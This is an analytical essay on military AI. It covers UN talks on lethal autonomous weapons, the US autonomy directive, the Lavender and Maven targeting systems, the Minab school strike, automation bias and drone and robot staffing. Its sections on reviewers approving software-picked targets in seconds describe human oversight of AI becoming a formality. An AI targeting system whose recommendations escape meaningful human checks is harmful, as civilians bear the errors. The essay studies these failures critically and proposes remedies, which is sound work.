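By September, 76 states supported negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch. A year earlier, 42 had joined a statement calling for them. Seventy of the 76 were parties to the CCW. They made up 55% of its membership, which would have been enough to win a majority vote. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to the legal news service Jurist.

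Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Austria had argued in September that another mandate for discussion would not settle any of the questions left open after ten years of discussion. Panama suggested that if the group had to repeat such a mandate, it should meet for five days at most.

Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the forms and methods. It also said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States preferred voluntary norms. According to the Lieber Institute, American delegates repeatedly argue that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that fixed standards could handicap forces whose enemies ignore them, and that commanders and operators remain accountable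 anyway.

China supported the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and wanted a next mandate that everyone could accept, but did not tell the September meeting whether the result should be binding. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

The conference gave the expert group a two-year mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay in banning autonomous weapons that target people.

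The new mandate requires the group to write an instrument, which is an advance on collecting "elements". But it postpones the question that divides the states, and any one state can still block a treaty in 2028.

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution affirming that both humanitarian law and human rights law apply to autonomous weapons. No state has a veto in the Assembly, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the resolution "a modest approach" and was disappointed that it supported the expert group's existing work without launching treaty negotiations.

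### The American directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, is more detailed than the Geneva text about who must approve a weapon. Its central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Designers must also verify the weapon's hardware and software and test it in realistic conditions, and lawyers must review it.

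Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before troops receive it. Each time, the under secretary for policy, one other under secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have to agree. The deputy secretary can waive this senior review if there is an urgent military need.

Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

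- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups that an operator has selected;
- weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks on objects such as incoming missiles, while an operator supervises;
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles in a similar way;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

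The directive as a whole does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed platforms.

The brigade's munition would need the full review, because nobody selects its target and it is not a defensive weapon. If an operator approved each dive, the same munition would be semi-autonomous and exempt. The exemption makes sense if the operator has time to look at the target, but it does not require any minimum time.

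The 2023 directive replaced one from 2012. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart of the approval steps and a working group to oversee them, but imposed no major new limits. On Tan's reading, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. This reflects what officials have approved so far, since the directive does not ban such weapons.

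The directive is also easy to change. A deputy secretary of defense signed the 2023 version, which replaced the previous one without needing a treaty or a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026 a White House memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. In a letter about the planned update, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and how the department would stop adversaries from manipulating the weapons into attacking friendly troops. It is unclear whether the department met the 3 September deadline.

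### What the rules leave out

The Geneva text and the directive contain little about software that recommends targets to a person. The Geneva definition covers systems that can engage a target without a human operator's intervention. If Maven produces a list of targets and an officer decides on each one, the attack is outside the definition, even if the officer approves them all. The December draft asked states to reduce automation bias only in the use of autonomous weapons, but the problem is at least as serious when a person approves a machine's suggestions all day.

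Because the chair emphasizes capability, the definition might cover a targeting program that could attack through connected drones without the approval step, even while an officer still approves its attacks. That would come close to the wider definition CSIS wants. Tan finds it unclear where the directive would place AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action to commanders.

States have begun to discuss military AI more broadly elsewhere, and held their first informal UN exchanges on it in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, argues that these exchanges could grow into a permanent forum, but that the great powers' reluctance to make rules together is an obstacle.

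The other large gap is policing. In the last week of the talks, Bangladesh and Pakistan wanted the legal standard to refer to international law generally, while Israel wanted it to refer only to humanitarian law. The United States suggested referring to the rules "applicable in armed conflict", and the chair later described the outcome in similar terms. Norway thought this wording could still include human rights law where it applies during a war, but the wording does not cover a police force that uses an autonomous weapon in peacetime.

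The December draft applied to civil wars as well as wars between states, so it would cover a counter-insurgency campaign in which an army sends autonomous drones against an organised armed group. If the same army used the same drones against a crowd at a checkpoint, that could count as police work, which the draft did not cover. Human rights law would still apply, with its much stricter limits on killing, but it has no specific provisions on autonomous weapons.

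In August, the ICRC warned that once autonomous weapons designed to attack people exist, they may spread to law enforcement, where their use would probably be incompatible with human rights law. It proposed banning these weapons altogether, but the group did not adopt the ban.

The American directive applies only within the Department of Defense. A city police force or a civilian border agency that bought an autonomous weapon would not have to put it through the directive's review.

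## What does a person decide when software picks the targets?

The Geneva text does not cover attacks that an officer approves from a list made by software, however brief the approval. The best-known list of this kind came from Lavender, an Israeli program that marked suspected militants in Gaza.

### Twenty seconds per name

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham revealed in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 how the army used Lavender. His account relies on testimony from six intelligence officers, according to Utrecht University. In Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 by how many characteristics of a militant they matched. The dataset behind the scores also included some civil defence workers. People with high scores became potential targets, and at one point as many as 37,000 people were listed.

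An officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male, according to one source in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), an excerpt from an investigation. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the program had picked someone. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

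Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. If one name in ten was wrong, Lavender misidentified about 3,700 people as militants.

That is not a count of deaths, since the army did not attack everyone on the list. "90% accurate" is also ambiguous, but it presumably means that one in ten people on the list was there by mistake. If Lavender had instead wrongly marked 10% of Gaza's roughly two million people, it would have produced about 200,000 false names, far more than the whole list.

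Checking that a target is male would catch a woman listed by mistake but not a male civil defence worker, and most of the people who resemble militants in the data are probably men. So the review could have removed only a small part of the 3,700.

Two earlier decisions mattered much more, and they left the individual officer little to decide. Somebody chose the score above which a person became a target, and a lower cut-off gives a longer list and probably a higher share of errors. The army also gave its officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists.

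The officers said the reviews were short because the list was long and most people on it were of low importance. But ten people could have spent five minutes on each name and finished in under eight working weeks.

The Israeli military replied that the program's data was only advisory and that humans still made the key decisions, according to an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover noted in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. The reply is compatible with much of what the officers said, because someone who approves a name after 20 seconds has formally made the decision.

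Fortune could not verify the officers' claims. In November 2025 the Belfer Center listed Lavender among the AI systems that armies have used in active conflicts, so there is now little dispute that it exists. The figures for its accuracy and the review time still come from anonymous testimony.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States used similar software on a larger scale in its air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Since late 2024 Maven has also included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic.

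CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how an attack looks on the screen. Computer-vision models find a possible target in live satellite or drone video and draw a yellow box around it. The user selects the box, and Maven ranks the aircraft or missiles that could hit the target, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. Analysts are still responsible for checking the models' labels.

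The language model adds further proposals. According to Klare, commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Maven also uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. If so, an officer may receive the target, the weapon and the legal argument from the same system, and only have to approve the strike.

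CSIS reports that Anthropic later refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. These terms did not rule out Maven's use in Iran, because a person approved the strikes.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. After three weeks the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Al-Monitor (2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that several armies had already used AI in targeting, but not at this scale and pace.

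Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, according to RTÉ. He added that AI could cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance with Al-Monitor, so there is no official review time to compare with Lavender's 20 seconds.

CSIS believes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its most striking evidence is the exercise in which 20 soldiers matched the output of the 2003 targeting cell of 2,000 people. That comparison measures productivity, but it doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct or how often the soldiers rejected a proposed target.

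The number of civilian deaths in Iran is uncertain. The group Human Rights Activists in Iran had verified at least 1,443 by 23 March, including at least 217 children, according to CIVIC's *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026). By 7 April the group had counted 1,701, plus another 714 dead whom it could not classify as civilian or military. NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* compares this count with a much lower estimate of 1,030 from Hengaw, a human-rights organisation based in Norway.

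These totals can't show whether Maven made the campaign more or less deadly for civilians, because they combine American and Israeli strikes and don't separate the targets that software proposed from those that people found. The argument about AI has therefore focused on one strike.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168. In September the mission concluded that the intended point of impact was the school, not the Revolutionary Guard compound nearby. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The White House rejected the findings.

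In March, an unnamed official said a preliminary American assessment had already found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). Members of Congress say a general submitted a first version of the full investigation in April and Central Command, which ran the campaign, then held on to it (Egypt Independent). The Pentagon had still not published the investigation in late October.

The building had once been part of the Guard compound. Satellite images show separate entrances by early 2016, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area from 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In 2019 an American intelligence analyst flagged the changes, but the people choosing targets never saw the note, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The newspaper also blamed systems that did not exchange information.

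Maven's contribution is less certain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on people involved in the internal review. They told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as a Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. They also said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

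Other officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gives a similar account from its own sources.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Leaving an old record uncorrected is a human error. A program that builds target lists from such records can pass the error on, and a busy officer may then mistake its recommendation for new evidence that the site is military. Even in the Bloomberg account, people made the decision. If that account is right, both the people and the software failed, and the staff who approved the target had a chance to correct the mistake.

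They probably also had time to review the target, since a school does not move and the US government chose when to start the campaign. But a longer review would have helped only if someone had checked a source other than the faulty record, such as a recent photograph.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, as rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm is better. People who have seen a system fail often distrust it afterwards, even if it is normally very reliable.

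Automation bias could easily develop in a targeting cell. If Lavender was right nine times out of ten, so was an officer who approved all of its recommendations, and that officer might never find out which approvals were wrong. Because each check takes effort and usually confirms the program's recommendation, people gradually stop checking.

In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down allied aircraft in two separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn trace the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment for distinguishing friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The units' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the problem worse.

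A Patriot crew has seconds to decide whether to trust a warning of an incoming missile. If the warning is correct, a crew that waits for more evidence may lose the base it is protecting. Reviewers of fixed targets in Gaza or Iran faced much less of this pressure.

Horowitz and Kahn tested who is most prone to automation bias in a preregistered experiment with 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Sweden and South Korea. The samples represented all adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI, and the researchers varied whether they described the adviser as highly competent or less competent.

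The researchers found the curve they expected. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those with the most background. People's responses also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how the adviser was described.

The result applies only loosely to a real targeting cell, because the participants were members of the public answering a survey and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little, because fairly junior personnel do such identification work and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the participants. Their argument seems plausible for recognising an aircraft, but it is less convincing for a staff officer whose commander is waiting for the next hundred targets.

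Evidence from real operations is scarce. *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review by the research group MINT Lab, describes the work it covers as thin on what is actually happening. One paper in the review, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warns that people with too much data to read will end up just clicking "accept, accept, accept". Another, by Brett Karlan, suggests that an officer who relies on an opaque program may act against his or her own values while sincerely believing that the decision expresses them.

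### What could make approval more than a formality?

A minimum review time is the simplest remedy to write into an order. Horowitz and Kahn treat it as well established that time pressure increases automation bias, so a minimum should at least remove one cause. The reviews would also take less staff time than opponents might expect. Reviewing 1,000 targets for five minutes each takes about 83 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 1,000 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 125 people, a small fraction of the 2,000 in the 2003 cell. Staff could also review fixed targets before a war begins.

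A minimum review time is harder to apply to mobile targets, because a missile launcher may drive away during the review. It also does not guarantee extra thought, since an officer could spend 20 seconds on the file and the rest of the five minutes waiting for the button to unlock.

Independent second checks are more promising. The table starts with the 3,700 wrong names on Lavender's list and assumes that each reviewer catches half of the errors he or she sees. That 50% and the other rates in the table are invented.

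| Review | Wrong names left |
|---|---|
| None | 3,700 |
| One reviewer | 1,850 |
| Two reviewers who judge independently | 925 |
| Two reviewers, the second of whom always agrees with the first | 1,850 |
| Two reviewers who both rely on the same false record | 3,700 |

The bottom row resembles what seems to have happened in Minab. A second reviewer helps only if they have a different source of information or look at the same information differently. The civilian-harm specialists might have done so, since their job is to ask who uses a building now. Their absence is therefore perhaps the most important detail in Bloomberg's account, though nobody can be sure they would have caught the error.

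If each independent reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of the 33,300 correct names, the army loses about 3,200 real militants from its list. Commanders would notice that loss sooner than the errors they had avoided.

Showing uncertainty means telling the user how likely a recommendation is to be wrong. People respond to such information, since Horowitz and Kahn found that the description of the adviser's competence made a difference. But one overall figure does little to show which recommendations to check. Air Force Times reports that, according to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time overall but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. A user who sees only the overall figure will trust Maven too much in bad weather and perhaps too little on a clear day.

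Even a well-calibrated figure might not have saved the school, because Maven could have correctly reported the building's location and how the records classified it. A useful warning would have been the date when someone last confirmed that the building was military.

A short introductory course in AI may be a bad idea, because on Horowitz and Kahn's curve, going from no knowledge of AI to a little could make automation bias worse. This weakens the case for training, though their study can't settle the question because they compared people who already differed in background and did not train anyone. The pattern is still worrying for Maven. Palantir claims that the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS estimates the current total at roughly 80,000. If Palantir is right, about three-quarters of them have used it for less than a year.

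No good evidence from actual targeting supports any of these remedies. None of the papers MINT Lab reviewed specified how much time a person needs to check a recommendation, what records should link it to the reasons for accepting it, or how operators would learn that the system had been wrong. Armies could measure some of this themselves by putting known errors, such as a school with an outdated label, into the target lists for an exercise and counting how many the officers approve. If they approve almost all of them, the approval step is a weak safeguard against such errors.

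### Do people choose better without software?

Defenders of AI targeting reply that people also bomb the wrong buildings. That is true, and a fair test would compare a person using software with the same person working without it.

The public figures comparing people with software are poor. In the 2024 Pentagon data, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, against Maven's 60%, but were still wrong in about one case in six. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since an assessment of the 2023–2024 exercises, so the gap may have closed. These figures also measure object recognition, such as identifying a vehicle in a photograph, which is a different task from deciding whether a building is still a barracks.

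A Belfer Center paper argues that AI could reduce misidentification, and describes systems built to detect passing civilians, recognise the symbols on humanitarian sites and pause an attack when the risk rises. These are good reasons to think software could protect civilians, but the paper does not report how often it has done so in a war.

The number of strikes matters as well as their accuracy. If an army strikes ten times as many targets, its error rate has to fall by 90% to keep the number of mistakes the same. Semafor blames people for Minab but also warns that automation could produce deadly errors at scale. The reply is weaker because faster targeting does more than get through the same list sooner. Maven can generate a new list within minutes of the last strike, which makes it easy to keep striking.

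Software could help find errors like the one in Minab. A program could compare old target records with recent satellite images and send every mismatch to an analyst. That would give people more to decide, and the play area would have been a good reason to stop.

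## Do drones and robots reduce the number of people a military needs?

Twenty soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell of 2,000, which was a saving in desk staff. The US Air Force's early experience with drones was discouraging for hopes that drones and robots would bring a similar saving in pilots and infantry. In 2009 its chief, General Norton Schwartz, told a conference in Dubai that drones were "very manpower-intensive" and that he was struggling to staff nearly 50 patrols over Iraq and Afghanistan, according to AINonline's *USAF chief outlines UAVs' manpower needs* (2010).

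### The staff behind one patrol

The Air Force generally needs four aircraft to keep one large drone over a region day and night, with three near the war and one at home for training. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives an official figure of about 170 people for each patrol by the Predator or its larger successor, the Reaper.

Most of the people needed for a Predator drone patrol don't fly the aircraft or operate its sensors. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* breaks down the staff of a patrol using a chart from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon. The patrol needed 76 people for maintenance and 52 to search the video and other data for useful information. Pilots and sensor operators made up less than 15% of the total.

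In November 2015, the Air Force set a minimum of ten crews per drone patrol, according to GAO's *Air Force*, a report by Congress's auditors. Each crew has a pilot and a sensor operator, so a patrol needs at least 20 people. With ten crews covering the 168 hours in a week, each spends about 17 hours at the controls. The auditors had found that pilots on smaller rosters had too little time for training. In September 2019, the Air Force still had only 1,320 drone pilots for 1,652 funded posts, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020).

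Remote operation keeps most of the crew away from the war. A small team overseas handles take-off and landing, and a crew in the United States flies the rest of the mission over an electronic link.

Using drones instead of crewed aircraft can save few people or none. The Congressional Budget Office's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021) estimates that a squadron of 12 Reaper drones needs 1,020 military personnel, including its share of support units and administration. That is only 19% fewer than the 1,260 needed for a squadron of 12 F-16 fighters. A squadron of Global Hawks, which are unarmed, high-altitude surveillance drones, needs 1,600, more than the F-16 squadron.

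Comparing squadrons slightly overstates how many people drones need relative to fighters, because a Reaper can watch one place for much longer than a fighter can. Keeping F-16s overhead all day would take many flights, many pilots and probably tanker aircraft with their crews. The Reaper almost certainly needs fewer people per hour of surveillance. But it would be a poor replacement for the F-16 in a major war, because CBO doubts that most of the Air Force's current drones could survive modern air defences.

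The Air Force also used its drones to watch more places. It flew 33 patrols in 2008 and 60 in 2015, so the staff per patrol would have had to fall by 45% to keep total staff from growing. Better sensors can add work too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012) quotes a forecast that wide-area cameras, which can film a whole city, would raise the number of analysts per patrol from 19 to as many as 2,000. The 19 and Time's 52 are evidently counts of different things.

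### How much would one operator for many drones save?

Schwartz wanted automation to cut these numbers. He said the Air Force needed 140 people per platform and could not sustain this indefinitely, according to *Too Many People Needed for Unmanned* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2018, *Air Force Wants to Decrease Manning for Its UAVs* reported that another general was still promising more surveillance "for less people, for less money".

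*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (Defense Science Board, 2012) attributes part of the staffing problem to haste. The military rushed prototypes to war, used them in ways their designers had not planned, and then added staff to work around the limitations. The report proposes three remedies. Software could handle take-off, landing and navigation so that one operator could manage several aircraft, although a person would still decide when to fire. Software could also help analysts process more data, and aircraft that monitored their own condition would need less maintenance.

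The table applies these remedies in turn to a patrol of 170 people. The staffing figures come from the sources above, with "everyone else" calculated by subtraction. The sizes of the cuts are invented.

| Job | Staff per patrol | One crew flies four patrols | Software also halves analysis | Maintenance also falls by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 76 | 76 | 76 | 57 |
| Analysis | 52 | 52 | 26 | 26 |
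| Flying and sensors | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Everyone else | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Total | 170 | 155 | 129 | 110 |

Letting one crew fly four patrols cuts the staff by only 9%, though it sounds like the most radical of the three changes. Halving the analysis cuts the staff by more. All three changes together still leave almost two-thirds of the staff.

The board warned against the "Substitution Myth", the belief that a machine can take a person's place without changing anyone else's work. For example, a crew that flies four aircraft needs a plan for when two of them find something at the same time.

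The number of drones one operator can handle also depends on how long each decision takes. Suppose each drone finds a possible target every 30 minutes and the operator spends five minutes on each target. Six drones would fill the operator's whole hour. If the operator spent only 20 seconds on each target, as officers reportedly did with the names Lavender produced, one person could handle 90 drones. An army can therefore increase the number of drones per operator just by making approval close to meaningless, and it can remove this limit entirely by no longer requiring approval.

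Ratios based on average workload also overstate how many drones one operator can supervise, because targets tend to come in bunches. An operator who can easily supervise ten drones on a quiet night may be unable to supervise three during an attack.

### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

Small drones in Ukraine need far fewer people than a Reaper patrol, but CSIS found that hitting one target with an FPV drone still takes three to six people. Each drone can attack only once, so the crew has to prepare another for the next attack.

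Jamming makes this worse, because every drone that loses its radio link and crashes wastes the crew's work. Both armies now use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot, according to Severini (2026) in *War by Other Means*. Radio jamming cannot break this link, but the cable limits the drone's range and movement. The pilot still has to steer, so the cable saves no labour during the flight.

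Another answer is to let the drone guide itself for the last stretch. In a typical design, the pilot flies towards the target and marks it on the video. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the link. The crew stays the same size but should waste fewer drones. If one flight in five hits without this software and three in five hit with it (both invented figures), the crew needs fewer than two flights per hit instead of five. This may save more than removing the pilot would, because the engineer and the commander would still be there.

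Drones that find their own targets would further reduce the number of people needed. Severini writes that both sides have fielded fully autonomous drones and that these have killed soldiers, but names no incident. CSIS contradicts itself on whether anyone has fielded such weapons, so it is hard to say how common they are. They are not yet the normal way to fight, since most systems still depend on a continuous link.

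### Robots on the ground

The evidence that machines have replaced soldiers is stronger for ground robots, at least in the most dangerous places. Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 supply, evacuation, combat and other missions in August 2026, or about 800 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. UNITED24 is a state-backed Ukrainian outlet, so the figure is best treated as an official claim.

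*We Joined a Secret Ukrainian Robot Mission to the Front Line* (Zakharchenko, 2026) is a journalist's first-hand account of accompanying a unit that used robots to deliver food and ammunition under threat from Russian drones. It confirms the practice but not the monthly total.

A supply robot spares soldiers from carrying supplies under fire. People still have to load, steer and repair it, and unload it at its destination. The number of people needed may not fall much, but fewer of them are on the road, where they are most likely to die. For an army short of soldiers, keeping them alive matters as much as needing fewer for each delivery.

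Ukraine has also attacked with robots alone. In December 2024, a National Guard brigade sent dozens of machines, piloted by soldiers elsewhere, against Russian positions near Lyptsi. According to Severini, the machines overran the positions, cleared mines and set up a defensive perimeter with no Ukrainian soldier present. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes a more recent attack near Dobropillya, in which operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns to kill a squad of five Russians.

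Robot attacks do not always succeed. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated a much larger one in the autumn. Axe expects the defeat to matter little, because Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these robots and a later attack could succeed. That is plausible, but unless the robots become more autonomous, so many of them will also need many operators and mechanics.

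Holding ground is a harder test for a robot than a raid. Amir (2026) reports in *'Not 300 but almost'* that one armed robot held a position for 45 days, in two-day stretches. This suggests that people had to recharge, rearm or repair it between stretches. If so, a crew looked after the robot throughout, but nobody had to live in the trench.

That also removes some work behind the front line. A Ukrainian quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* points out that robots don't need food, water or logs for building shelters. Replacing a soldier at a forward position with a robot therefore saves some supply trips, although the robot needs ammunition and power.

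Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, describes a front line that machines increasingly hold. There are few public figures for the crews behind them, so it is hard to know how many soldiers each robot really replaces. There is also little public evidence that one person routinely directs many armed robots in combat. Ukraine's military has launched a competition for new designs, with the stated aim of maximum automation of the front. The announcement includes an AI-generated picture of humanoid robots firing guns, which is not evidence that such robots are in use.

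### Why automation can create work

Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology, argues that we should expect this movement of labour. His paper *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to a family nearby.

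AI makes prediction easier, which makes the good data and clear judgement needed alongside it more valuable. Companies can often supply both because they work under stable laws, with shared technical standards and goals that managers agree on. In war, the enemy hides and falsifies data, conditions change quickly, and people on the same side disagree about their goals.

Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in the most bureaucratic parts of military life, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. Even there, people have to maintain the data, repair the software and decide what it should predict. Lindsay concludes that more AI will make armed forces "more reliant on people, not less".

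One of his examples is the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on it because he thought that nobody could make its software reliable before its first real use. Other military software became reliable only because people kept fixing it in the field, and the navy sometimes flew programmers to ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such fixes.

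Evidence from recent wars supports much of this. Robots took on supply runs early, which makes sense because a supply run has a known destination and its success is easy to check. The school in Minab is a grim example of what happens when a fast system relies on a record that nobody has corrected.

But Lindsay's argument that war provides too little data is weaker for a long war under constant surveillance. Ukraine's Avengers program analyses drone video on a huge scale, which gives its developers plenty of examples to learn from. Lindsay also wrote about AI as a tool for prediction, whereas Maven now ranks targets and proposes weapons. People still set the aims, but software now does some of the work that he mostly reserved for human judgement.

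A military can also be "more reliant on people" while having fewer of them. If 20 officers do the work of 2,000, the army depends heavily on each of the 20 but employs 1,980 fewer people.

### Will software take over the support work too?

This is the best case against Lindsay. In Severini's account, machines may gradually take over the fighting while people move into maintenance, refinement and training. If AI then learns to do much of that work too, there will be no other roles for those people to take.

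The evidence that automation reduces the number of people needed is strongest for analysis. Maven's exercise result suggests that far fewer people are needed to choose targets. If software could search drone video as efficiently, most of the 52 analysts on a Predator patrol might be unnecessary. The forecast of 2,000 analysts was based on the assumption that people would have to watch what the new cameras recorded, which now looks badly dated.

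The saving in maintenance staff is less certain. A program can predict when an engine part will fail and order a replacement, but a mechanic still has to fit it. Since maintenance is the largest group in the Predator figures, this limits the total saving until robots can do the physical work as well.

Armies may also use the labor they save to do more. American forces in Iran used Maven to strike far more targets in a day, rather than to strike the same number with fewer staff. In the Air & Space Forces Association's session *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Air Force and Space Force officials and a Google representative discussed AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps. The session focused on the tempo of operations.

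### Which jobs have gone?

Drones and robots have removed some jobs from particular places. A Reaper has no pilot on board, and on some Ukrainian supply routes nobody carries the ammunition. Robots have also begun to lay wire barriers at the front, work that used to expose engineers to enemy fire (Udinmwen, 2026, *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work*). Targeting staffs may have shrunk the most, although the evidence comes mainly from an exercise.

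Drones and robots have moved more military jobs than they have eliminated. Drone pilots work from Nevada or a Ukrainian cellar, and some machine-gunners have become robot operators. Militaries still need mechanics, commanders and people to load the machines, as well as infantry wherever robots cannot yet hold the ground. Two separate questions are whether an army could control a hostile population with so few soldiers present, and whether the remaining staff would be loyal.

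Other jobs have moved to companies and are not included in counts of soldiers. Palantir sends engineers to work alongside the forces that use its software. During the Iran war, SpaceX and the Pentagon argued over which satellite subscription American drones needed, and the cost of each drone doubled, according to Severini. An army that buys such services may need fewer soldiers, but it also depends on people it does not command.

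## Can counter-insurgency be done without soldiers?

Hitting targets is only part of counter-insurgency. A government also has to find fighters who look like civilians, and keep them from coming back once it has driven them out. American guidance from the 2000s implied that this would take about 40,000 soldiers and police in a city of two million. If machines could do most of that work, governments could fight insurgencies or occupy foreign cities that they now leave alone for lack of troops.

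### Why governments depend on what civilians tell them

An insurgent can shoot at a patrol, hide his rifle and go home. He then looks like any other man on the street to a drone overhead. His neighbours may know that he was out, who his cousins are and which shop sends him food, so a government that wants to find him usually needs one of them to talk.

Insurgents also know that security forces depend on local people for information. From 1955 to 1959, a Greek Cypriot movement called EOKA fought British rule in Cyprus, hoping for union with Greece. *Force structure and counterinsurgency outcome* (Scarinzi, 2021) reports that EOKA had almost 300 trained fighters, while about 750 people in village groups supplied food, shelter and information about the British. EOKA's spies in the police helped it choose Greek Cypriot officers to assassinate. By the end of the first summer, officers were resigning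 in large numbers or had stopped investigating. Britain recruited Turkish Cypriots instead, and by 1956 they made up 60% of the police. Few of them spoke Greek or had connections among Greek Cypriots, the only people who could have informed on EOKA.

It is also hard to find insurgents by screening everyone because they are such a small share of the population. Cyprus had roughly half a million people, and about one in 500 belonged to EOKA's fighting or village groups. Suppose a program could pick out 90% of these members and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else (both figures are invented). It would list 945 insurgents and about 4,990 innocent people, so fewer than one name in six would be right. Somebody who knew the villages would still have to separate the insurgents from the innocent.

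An army that cannot tell insurgents from civilians is likely to use force against the wrong people. Their families then have a reason to help the insurgents, for protection or revenge.

### Is there a minimum number of troops?

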